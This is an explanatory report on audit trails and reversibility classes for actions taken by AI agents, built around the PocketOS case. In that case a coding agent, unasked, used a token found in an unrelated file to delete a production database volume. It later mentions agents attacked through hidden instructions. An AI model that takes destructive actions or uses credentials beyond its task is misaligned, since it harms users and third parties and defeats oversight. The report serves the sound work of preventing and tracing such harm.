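# Audit logging of irreversible actions taken by AI agents, including effects on other people's data

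## What an audit trail of agent actions is for

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task for someone by using software tools, such as databases, email or payment services. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for the reader to act on, an agent can delete a record, send a message or make a payment itself. A tool call is a request from an agent to a piece of software that names an operation and supplies its arguments. An audit trail of agent actions is a protected, ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what an agent did, for whom, under what authority and with what effect.

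The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and sets its permissions. A company that runs an agent on its own systems is both user and operator. An affected third party is anyone else whose data, account or interests an action touches. Third parties matter a good deal to audit logging because they never chose to use the agent and usually cannot see what it did.

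### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for tests, when it hit a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

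To give Railway an instruction, a program has to present a token, a string of characters that works like a password. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could do more. The agent used it to send one request to Railway's programming interface (API), containing the operation "volumeDelete" and the identifier of a volume. That volume held the production database that the rental firms were using. The API required no confirmation, and the whole process took nine seconds. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, so those were lost too. The newest copy Crane could access was three months old.

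The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing PocketOS's newest customers, but their accounts did not exist in the restored database.

When Crane wrote the post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Early press reports treated the loss as permanent, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. Railway later recovered the database, and the customer has all its data again, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own post on the incident. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed this to ABC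 News and said the data was restored about 30 minutes after they made contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer sets up its own. The agent's request had gone through an old API route that made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

Railway also changed its API, which the agent had used to delete a volume, so that it holds every volume deletion for 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it. The dashboard already did this, but the API had deleted volumes immediately. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

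The rescue did not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms, and the same recovery is not available for every kind of data loss. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had wiped the contents of a database asked for the same help. A reply called the two cases very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot for that event. Whether an action is irreversible thus depends on which means of recovery the person responsible can use. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five classes on the same basis.

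### The questions a trail has to answer

Anyone investigating a case like this wants to know what the agent did, for whom, under what authority, to whose data, and why. The PocketOS records cover some of these points better than others.

It is easy to establish what the agent did, since Crane and Railway both published the same request, but harder to establish for whom it acted. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API treated the request exactly as it would have treated a command from an engineer or an automated build script. The token can be traced to PocketOS's account, but nothing in the published request distinguishes the agent from Crane.

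The two sides disagree about authority. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project or environment, but concedes that the flow for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick. I think they disagree partly because "authority" can mean either what the token allowed or what the person who created it meant to permit.

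The token allowed the deletion, but nobody at PocketOS had meant to permit it. An investigator needs a record of both what an agent's credentials made technically possible and what its task permitted, a distinction Shi and DiFranzo (2026) make for coding agents in *When Agents Act Unwatched*.

The request contains a volume identifier but doesn't mention any rental firm or renter, so it doesn't show whose data was at stake. Crane had to work out the missing bookings from other companies' records. The evidence for why the agent acted is Crane's account of the credential mismatch and a written "confession" that the agent produced when Crane asked for one afterwards, which is a poor substitute for a record made at the time.

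*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list. An auditor should be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The paper calls a system auditable if it produces and preserves enough evidence to establish these things, and treats accountability as the goal that this evidence makes possible. Its list adds the trustworthiness of the record, which matters when two companies are in dispute, but doesn't separately cover the people whose data the action affected. Shi and DiFranzo do cover them. They think a third party may need only a small part of the record: the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get the result corrected.

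### How an audit trail differs from other records

The glossary of NIST, the US standards body, includes several official definitions of *audit trail*. One is a record of who accessed a system and what operations they performed in a given period. A more demanding one is a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events leading to an operation, from beginning to end. An agent's operator needs the second kind, because a list of logins and operations would show only that PocketOS's token deleted a volume.

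Most agent systems already produce a debugging trace, a step-by-step history that developers use to find out why a task failed. It shares much of its content with an audit trail but is meant for a different reader. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that common tracing tools assume one cooperative party writes and reads the log, and can change it. Such a log is fine for fixing bugs but useless in a dispute where the operator has a reason to alter it. A trace also tends to omit what developers don't need. Shi and DiFranzo note that it may show that the agent sent a message, but not which user request justified the recipient, which policy allowed it, whether the message contained private data, or who could retract it.

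They looked for such gaps in 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 37 clearly included traces or monitoring, 2 clearly included a way to undo or repair an action, and 1 clearly included a way for someone to challenge an action. Thirty clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but few of those gave a procedure for dealing with the people affected. One person did most of the coding, the sample was chosen for its detail, and companies may well have controls that they do not publish. The counts therefore describe only what outsiders, including affected third parties, can see.

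A chat transcript is even further from an audit trail. It contains what the user typed and what the agent replied, and a reply may briefly summarize many tool calls across several data sources without showing which one did the damage. The summary is also the agent's own description of its work, so the record format of Bindschaedler and colleagues has an effects field for the observable outcome (the returned value, the changed state, the error) that excludes the agent's interpretation of it.

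Live monitoring watches the agent as it works and may stop a tool call before it runs. Nian and colleagues argue that a record is still needed, because someone has to explain a blocked action, and an allowed action that later turns out to be harmful needs a trace. The same system can do both monitoring and recording. Aegis, from the same research group, intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record of the decision. In a test of 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so speed is not much of an objection to keeping a record, at least on that evidence.

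### Why ordinary logs fall short

Companies' existing logs are not enough, partly because agents often act under a person's account, and a conventional access log then records the agent's work as that person's. After the PocketOS incident, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argued in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* that an agent needs its own account and its own real-time audit trail. A separate account would still not identify the person who gave the agent its task. A proposed NIST project, described in Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, would look at ways to trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the human who delegated the permission.

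Agents also choose their steps as they go. With an ordinary program, an engineer can trace a puzzling log entry back through the code. No line of code at PocketOS specified that a credential mismatch should lead to deleting a volume. An agent's path exists only in that particular run, so if the log misses part of it, nobody can look it up later. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked a first version of the email, that the agent changed the content and tried again, or that a human approved the second attempt. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it.

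Reconstructing an incident is also harder when several companies are involved. The PocketOS case involved PocketOS's own files, Cursor's software, Anthropic's model and Railway's API, and Stripe held much of the evidence needed for the repair. Each company keeps its own logs for its own purposes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping trails coherent across agents and organisations. This works only where such a layer exists. An investigator who has only some of the records may also mistake a missing record for evidence that nothing happened at that step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explicitly requires a reconstruction to distinguish between the two.

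On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to CyberScoop, the guidance warns that agents' logs are hard to parse, which makes it difficult to trace what went wrong. It also lists deleted audit trails among the possible consequences of a failure.

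### Detection, tracing and notice

How fast should all this work? The question needs splitting, because three delays separate an action from the moment the people it harmed hear about it. Suppose that an agent acts at time t₀, someone discovers the problem at t₁, investigators know who was affected and why at t₂, and those people receive word at t₃. Then:

- detection time is t₁ − t₀
- tracing time is t₂ − t₁
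- notice time is t₃ − t₂

An affected third party experiences only the total, t₃ − t₀. A good audit trail mainly shortens the middle part.

PocketOS detected the deletion and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, all within ten minutes. Tracing took much longer. The request was known by the time of Crane's post, but piecing together the missing bookings took all of Saturday, and Crane expected it to take weeks to resolve the mismatch with Stripe's records. Crane does not say when the rental firms were told.

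Of detection, tracing and notice, only tracing can realistically be done "within minutes". Detection depends on somebody noticing the problem. A missing database is obvious, but a message with the wrong attachment may go unnoticed until the recipient complains, which happens the next day in the email example from Nian and colleagues. Notice also depends on people, because someone has to decide what to say, find contact details for strangers and perhaps consult a lawyer. Tracing can take only a search if the right records exist and somebody has already linked them.

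Some experimental evidence supports this. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic agent logs and compared two ways of searching them. When they looked for the relevant policy check, a text search of plain logs returned 79 entries, only one of which was right, while a search on structured fields returned only the right one. When they looked for whether another agent had delegated the destructive action, the text search returned 13 entries, again with one right, and the structured search made no errors. However, the researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and they compared their system with plain logs rather than with a mature audit product. They also measured precision but not how long tracing took. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not carried out a complete audit on any deployed system. Tracing within minutes is therefore a design target. It is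 plausible for an operator that holds all the records itself, but not when another company has the answer, as Crane found while waiting more than 30 hours for Railway.

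## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Fast tracing depends on records that already exist, and some information has to be recorded before an action runs. If an agent overwrites a file, the log can show the old contents only if some program copied them first. A person's approval also has to come before the action. A logging system therefore has to classify each tool call before it runs, using the tool's name, its arguments and whatever the operator knows about the environment. The system then uses the class to decide how much to record, whether to save the prior state, and whether to require a person's approval.

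Many calls only read data, so treating every call as dangerous would be simpler but excessive. Constant approval requests would make an agent tiresome to use, and saved copies create privacy risks of their own. Treating every call lightly can leave too little in the log. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. Such a record may be enough for a harmless lookup, but not for a deletion.

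### The five classes

The classes in *Can You Undo It?*, by Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi, run from R0 to R4. Each class describes what happens if a call succeeds as requested, so the scheme doesn't cover malfunctioning tools. Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to outside software.

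| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Share of the 536 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no outside state | Act without asking | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 3.4% |
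| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act autonomously | 21.5% |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. Changes to access rights and credentials go into R3 as a matter of policy. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are in R4. The researchers prepared these draft labels with AI assistance, and the counts don't measure how often agents use the tools.

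Exact restoration, the test for R1, has three conditions:

- Someone has recorded the prior state in full.
- The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can meet the requirement for a full record without making the action reversible, because a log entry doesn't give anyone the authority to undo the action and can't retrieve what has already reached outsiders. By this test, the PocketOS deletion was not R1, even though the data was recovered, because Crane could not restore Railway's snapshot himself and the loss had already affected the rental firms' customers.

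### How arguments change the class

A tool's name is often not enough to classify a call. The file-editing tool on one of the MCP servers has a preview option that shows the proposed change without writing it. A preview is R0, but a real edit with the same tool starts at R4 because it replaces text that may exist nowhere else. The edit becomes R1 only if the operator has declared how to save and restore the file, the system confirms before the edit that it has saved a copy, and no outsider is involved. Waghmare and Sufi ran two previews and four real edits. The previews left the file unchanged, and the saved copies restored it exactly after each edit.

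Their classifier first assigns each call a class based on the tool's broadest possible effect, then checks an ordered list of rules and applies the first that matches the call's arguments. If an argument is missing or unfamiliar, the call keeps its starting class. The classifier normally assigns R4 to tools it doesn't recognise.

A rule that lowers the class should describe a safe form of the call, not just check that a dangerous word is absent. A SQL database command that begins with SELECT normally reads data, but it may call a function that changes something. Reviewers miss such details too. An AI system recommended R0 for a browser search tool because it overlooked an option to write the results to a file.

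All 738 checks of the argument rules produced the expected class. But the researchers derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks test whether the software follows the rules, not whether the rules are right.

### What tools declare about themselves

MCP already lets a server attach four hints to each tool, indicating whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only add something, whether an agent can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. According to a post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a tool without hints counts as potentially destructive, unsafe to repeat and connected to the outside world. The post also warns that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, so hints from an untrusted server don't justify skipping an approval.

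Even truthful hints leave out information needed to classify an action. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints of 481 tools into their classes and compared the results with their own labels. The two differed for 118 tools, or 24.5%. The class from the hints was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33. No combination of hints can produce R2, because no hint covers an action that someone can reverse at a price.

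Some of these differences affect whether a person must approve a call. For 20 tools, the hints would let a call through without the approval that the researchers' label requires, and for 41, the hints would require approval where the label doesn't. Ten tools labelled R4 had hints marking them as read-only. The labels are only drafts, so either the hint or the label may be wrong in a given case.

Many tools have no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 working servers and found no hints on 58.8% of them. Servers annotated either all of their tools or none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) counted 98,291 tools and found that only 26% lacked hints. But a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools counted and filled in every hint on each one. Without that publisher, the share lacking hints rises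 to 47%. Only 3.1% of all the tools carried hints that declared an actual destructive operation.

An operator can start with hints, but it needs its own list of classes and a mechanism that uses them. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 90% of destructive MCP tools have no confirmation step on the server. The application that runs the agent could ask for confirmation instead, but 32 of the 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits they examined had no approval step by default.

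### Disagreement over the middle classes

Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 of the 536 tools and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Because Sufi co-authored the scheme and approved AI proposals in batches for 139 of the ratings, the 51% match rate does not measure accuracy or show how consistently independent reviewers would assign these classes.

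The breakdown of disagreements by class is more useful than the total. The review kept 28 of the 34 sampled R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only 1 of the 31 R1 labels. It moved 15 of the other R1 tools to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. This is a concern because R1 is the class in which an agent may change something without asking first.

Reviewers may disagree about what counts as being seen by an outsider. If an agent edits a record and the system automatically notifies someone, the class under the scheme depends only on whether the edit is recoverable. A reviewer who treats the notification as a disclosure will choose a higher class. Reviewers may also disagree about who could carry out the recovery. Two companies could easily put the same action in different classes, so a log that holds only "R1" is hard to interpret later. The log should also record the rule and any local exception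 that produced the class.

### When undoing the mistake erases later work

An action correctly labeled R1 may still be unsafe to undo, because someone may have built on the changed state since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers tried three ways to remove the agent's edit. They repeated this with four versions of the file.

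Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A stricter method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, which protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the mistake and kept the colleague's paragraph. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

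The same thing happened in SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Dropping the table returned the database to its exact starting state but also destroyed that row. A test that only compared the database before and after would have shown a perfect recovery.

Git, which programmers use to store successive versions of their files, has a documented undo that moves a project back by one commit, a saved set of changes. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this error. The undo also failed if the agent had committed during an unfinished merge of two versions, because it restored the files but not Git's record of the merge.

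A conditional update worked best in the database. The researchers saved a row's old value and wrote it back only if the row still held the value the agent had written. If someone had changed the row since, the update did nothing. To support this kind of repair, a log must record the value both before and after the action.

These were small tests on invented data. The edits took place one after another, so the tests do not cover two people writing at the same time. The classifier does not save or restore data, so the experimenters' scripts did that. The results show that these failures can happen, but not how often.

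### Saving the old state and protecting the copy

Prior-state capture means saving what an action will change before the action runs. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the operator first declares which state to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The system must then confirm that the copy exists before the call goes ahead. If the copy fails, the call returns to its original class, usually with a request for approval. If the copy succeeds, the audit record includes a reference to it so that investigators can find it.

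*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, saves a file's old bytes in Git's storage before a file tool writes anything. When the agent finishes its turn, the system groups the saved versions into one undo point. *L3M* also rates how reversible each tool is, based on the least reversible kind of effect the tool may have. A developer may declare a tool less reversible than its rating, but the system refuses to start if a tool is declared more reversible. This removes one weakness of MCP hints, which let a server make any claim about its tools.

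Capture applies to only a narrow range of actions, though. Waghmare and Sufi examined 59 recorded cases in which an agent added text to a file, and only 15 met their conditions for a private saved copy. A copy of one file also doesn't help undo a payment, permission change or automated process that the same call triggers.

Soft deletion marks a record as deleted and hides it, but erases it only after a set period, as Railway now does with its 48-hour delay. The original stays where it was, so nobody has to predict which records will matter. If the actor can cancel the deletion during that period and no outsider has reacted, the action may count as R1. Once the period ends, it is R4 unless another copy exists. The log should therefore include the time of final erasure, so that an investigator knows how long the deletion can still be cancelled.

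Both methods depend on the agent being unable to destroy the saved material. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping the recovery path outside the failure domain, which is everything that one fault can damage. She describes a database incident in which the main data and the recovery data were both within reach, and notes that a warning in the agent's instructions would not have changed that. In the PocketOS case, Railway's off-site backups were outside the failure domain because the agent's request could not touch them.

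This is in some tension with the conditions for R1, which require that the actor can restore the old state. Separating the permissions resolves it. An agent can be allowed to read a saved copy and restore from it, but not to change the copy, delete it or shorten how long the operator keeps it. The same separation applies to soft deletion, where a tool that empties the bin immediately needs tighter control than one that moves items into it.

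### Compensation

If nobody can restore the earlier state, a further action may compensate for the change, such as a refund for a wrong charge or a correction for a wrong statement. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces this way of classifying agent actions to the saga, a 1987 database technique that pairs the steps of a long transaction with compensating actions.

Trofimov and Novikov show how compensation can fall short. An agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel but cannot get a refund for the flight, so the user is left with a ticket from a failed plan, even though every tool call worked as intended.

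Compensation can also do harm. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before it gets a response. If it issues a refund without checking and the payment never went through, it has given money away. If it pays again and the original payment did go through, the recipient gets paid twice. Trofimov and Novikov therefore distinguish between what happened and what the agent's software has confirmed, and include "unknown" as a possible outcome alongside success and failure. They also treat a compensating action as a new effect in the world, so a refund needs its own log entry, linked to the original payment, and shouldn't overwrite the payment's status with "reversed".

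Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, try to find the compensating steps before the agent acts. Their system searches a hand-written list of tools and their opposites for a sequence that would undo the proposed call. For a compensating step, the score is

φ = w × (1 − l),

where w is the confidence of the person who wrote the entry and l is the share lost, such as a cancellation fee. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the system refuses any call that scores below 0.80. With full confidence, for instance, a loss of 0.1 gives 0.9 and the call passes, while a loss of 0.3 gives 0.7 and it does not.

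Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. The gate helped four of the six models on airline tasks, but retail scores often fell, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. Many legitimate requests involve something hard to reverse, so a gate based only on reversibility will also block useful work. The scores measured task completion, not how much harm the gate prevented.

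### What a backup cannot bring back

If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, restoring the sender's mailbox from a backup does not affect what the recipient has already read, copied or forwarded. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in class R4, even if the agent can delete the stored message, and an operator cannot lower that class with a local exception. The recipient may also act on what they learn. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, a supplier acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws, and the withdrawal does not reverse what the supplier did. The only reliable control is to delay the message or limit who can see it before it is sent.

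A tool that appears only to read data can also disclose it. Requesting a web page sends the page's address to an outside server, and the address can contain private data. Once the agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's session guard therefore raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved the destination.

They applied this rule to recordings of agents under attack through hidden instructions. In 29 runs they could identify the harmful action, and the guard would have paused all 29. A simple rule that asks before any write would have paused 18. The guard would have paused the other 11 because it treats web visits as possible leaks. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. At least in these recordings from one model, sorting actions into classes made requests for approval slightly better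 targeted but no less frequent.

Some actions can't be fully undone even when the data they changed can be restored. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a task in which a change requires approval from an advisory board. An agent that makes the change without approval can reset the field to its old value, so the tool is correctly labelled reversible, but the agent has still acted without approval. Classifying actions only by the tool used would miss this.

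### How often agents do things they cannot undo

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

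Claude assigned these labels from the context of each call. Researchers could not inspect the underlying data because of privacy limits, but they found that Claude often overestimated human involvement. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where agents make many small edits, and the sample gives more weight to deployments that make many calls. Anthropic couldn't always tell a real action from a test, and it had a limited view of its customers' systems. The data runs only to early 2026.

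Even if few calls are irreversible, the chance that a task includes at least one grows with the number of calls. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. This only illustrates the scale, because real actions are not independent, and a coding task may include no irreversible actions while an email agent takes them all day.

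The 0.8% is also consistent with the 21.5% of tools in R4, because agents may rarely use those tools. Such figures depend heavily on the kind of work. In Waghmare and Sufi's ordinary runs, which were mostly simulated customer service, the guard would have asked for approval on 22% of calls, including calls for actions that someone could reverse at a cost.

Human approval may become less common as people get used to agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, so they were still paying attention, but interrupting an agent doesn't undo a message it has already sent.

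Few systems include a way to undo an agent's actions. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found that 27 included any form of rollback. That count covers restoring an agent's memory and reversing a partly completed task as well as undoing an effect on the outside world, which they consider even rarer. Shi and DiFranzo's smaller survey also suggests that rollback is rare, though both surveys may miss systems that companies run but don't publish anything about.

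Newer systems cover parts of the problem. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working context and its environment together, and keeps information from the abandoned attempt for the agent to use when it tries again. Trofimov and Novikov compared six other recent designs and found that none handled all eight of the failures they describe, and none could control how outsiders react.

Rollback can create a new irreversible action. If an operator restores an agent to a point before it made a payment, the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. ACRFence, a 2026 proposal, keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to limit such repeats. The audit trail must also be stored outside whatever the operator restores, or the rollback would erase the evidence of the payment.

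## What the record of an action should contain

Protecting the log from rollbacks helps only if each entry contains the information an investigator will need. An invented example shows what that information is.

Maria works in sales at a company whose staff share one customer database. She asks the company's agent to remove the duplicates. The agent compares names and email addresses, picks out 412 contacts as duplicates, asks Maria to confirm, and deletes them. Maria had entered 340 of them. Six colleagues had entered the other 72, and nobody consulted those colleagues. Some of the 72 may not be duplicates, since two customers at the same firm can share a name or an office email address.

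Maria is the user and her company is the operator. The six colleagues are affected third parties, and so are the customers whose details the contacts held. The company has a rule that a person must approve any deletion of more than 50 contacts beforehand. A full record of the deletion could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | A-2291 | Which action the entry describes |
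| Trace identifier | T-0874 | Which entries in other systems belong to the same task |
| User | Maria, account 118 | For whom the agent acted |
| Agent and model version | contacts-agent 3.1, September 2026 model | Which program and model produced the request |
| Instruction | "Remove the duplicates from the customer database" | What Maria asked for |
| Tool and full arguments | delete_contacts, with a list of 412 contact identifiers | What the agent requested |
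| Permission check | Allowed under rule 7: sales staff may delete contacts | Why the system let the call through |
| Approval | Maria, 10:41:48, in reply to "Delete 412 duplicate contacts?" | Whether a person agreed, and to what |
| Reversibility class | R1, because a full copy exists and the agent may restore it | Whether the operator expected to be able to undo the action |
| Saved prior state | Copy S-560, available until 13 November | Where the deleted contacts are now |
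| Write set | 412 contact identifiers, all deleted | Which records changed |
| Owners | Maria 340, six named colleagues 72 | Whose records they were |
| Outcome | Success: 412 deleted, 0 failed | Whether the call did what the agent requested |
| Time | Requested 10:42:07, finished 10:42:09 UTC, 14 October 2026 | When it happened, and in what order |

### What goes missing without each field

The identifiers are most useful after the event. If the company restores the 72 contacts, the action identifier links the log entry for the restoration to the one for the deletion. Without a trace identifier, an investigator has to match the agent's log to the database's log by timestamp, which is unreliable when two tasks run at once.

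If the record omits the user, it shows only that the company's agent deleted some contacts. Version numbers help to find other people affected by the same fault. If version 3.1 of the agent introduced a bad rule for spotting duplicates, every deletion by that version needs checking, and the version number identifies those deletions. The model needs its own version number because the same agent program can behave differently with a new model.

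The record should contain the user's exact instruction. For example, "Remove the duplicates from the customer database" does not specify whether the user meant their own contacts or everyone's, and a summary such as "database cleanup" would hide that ambiguity. Without the instruction, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent went beyond its task or the task was too broad.

The arguments and the write set look alike in this case, but the arguments contain what the agent requested and the write set contains what changed. If the tool had taken a condition instead of a list, such as "delete contacts that share an email address", the arguments would not identify any contact, and running the same condition the next day would not find the deleted ones. Only the write set would show whether the deletion stopped after 300 contacts or also removed the notes attached to each contact.

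The permission check shows what the system allowed, and the approval shows what a person agreed to. The approval entry includes the question Maria saw, which did not mention her colleagues. Without the question, the log would show only "approved by Maria", and she would appear to have knowingly agreed to delete other people's work.

The record gives a reason for the reversibility class because reviewers can disagree about it. In this example, R1 is correct only if colleagues in the same company do not count as outsiders. The company can restore the contacts from the saved copy until it expires on 13 November, but may not do so if the record lacks a pointer to the copy.

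The system should fill in the owners field when the action runs. "Owner" here means the colleague who entered the contact. This field is the easiest to leave out, because an investigator could look up each identifier in the saved copy while the copy exists. From 14 November, a log with a write set but no owners would contain 412 identifiers that an investigator couldn't trace to an owner. The customers' names can stay in the saved copy, which keeps some personal data out of the log.

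The record should include the action's outcome, because otherwise a failed request looks the same as a completed deletion. It should also include times precise enough to show that Maria approved the deletion before it happened.

### Five conditions for an audit verdict

This list of fields comes from asking what an investigator would want to know. Nian and colleagues reach a similar place from the other end. They start with the verdict that an auditor should be able to give, and work back to the evidence it requires. They write the verdict as

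V = (s, c, ν, r, σ),

where s is the action, c is the context in which it took place, ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each of the five parts depends on a different property of the system, and each property has two measures.

| Dimension | Part of the verdict | Measures |
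|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | s | Share of relevant actions that appear in the log; share of the necessary fields that survive for each of them |
| Lifecycle coverage | c | Share of the run's phases that the log shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | ν | Share of rules that the log can settle; delay between a violation and the moment the log can reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution | r | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |
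| Evidence integrity | σ | Level of protection, from none to digitally signed; time needed to verify the record |

Action recoverability has two measures, one for missing log entries and one for incomplete entries. Suppose Maria's task involved four relevant actions: the search for duplicates, the approval, the saving of the copy and the deletion. If all four appear in the log, coverage is 4/4 = 1. If reconstructing the deletion takes five fields (tool, arguments, write set, outcome and time) and the log has only the tool, outcome and time, the deletion scores 3/5 = 0.6. The paper calls the average of these scores over all logged actions *record fidelity*.

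That average can mislead. If the other three entries are complete, fidelity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.9, which looks high even though the one entry that matters to the six colleagues lacks the arguments and the write set. An operator that adopts the measure would do better to calculate it separately for actions that are hard to undo.

Lifecycle coverage similarly needs two measures, because a log that shows 90% of the phases may have missed one step or a thousand. Neither measure shows whether a missing phase never happened or just wasn't logged. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicitly marking the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity, but they treat it as an open problem.

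Responsibility attribution traces an action from the tool back through the agent to Maria, and an action counts as complete only if no link in this chain is missing. Evidence integrity has four levels: no protection, an append-only log, a log that links its entries by hashes so that later changes can be detected, and a signed log. The other four dimensions depend on evidence integrity.

The paper calls a run auditable if seven of these measures reach thresholds that the operator sets. It gives no guidance on setting them, so two companies could both call their agents auditable and mean very different things. To make claims easier to compare, the paper proposes an *Auditability Card*, on which a developer states what the system records under each dimension and what happens when logs are missing. The sample card describes the group's Aegis tool, which records each call's name, full arguments,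 output, time and policy decision, but has no built-in way to recover from missing logs. The card does not mention a list of changed records or their owners.

### How one missing field leaves a rule undecided

Policy checkability is the strictest of the five dimensions, because one omission can make a log fail it completely. Nian and colleagues consider only structural policies, which are rules that software can check against recorded facts, such as the company's rule about deletions of more than 50 contacts. The check returns comply, violate, or ⊥, which means that the log has too little information to decide.

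Their Proposition 1 gives a condition for the third result, ⊥. Let F be the set of fields that a rule needs, and let S be the non-empty set of steps in the run whose records could supply them. If some field in F is missing from the record of every step in S, the result is ⊥, because an auditor has to find every field in F among those records to decide the rule.

In Maria's case, the rule needs four fields:

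F = {tool, number of contacts, approval, time}.

With the full record, an auditor sees a deletion of 412 contacts at 10:42:07 and an approval at 10:41:48, so the agent complied. If the approval field said "none", the agent would have violated the rule. Now remove the field from the log format altogether. What remains is

{tool, number of contacts, time},

and this is identical whether Maria approved the deletion or nobody did. Two different histories have left the same log, so no amount of care in reading it will tell them apart.

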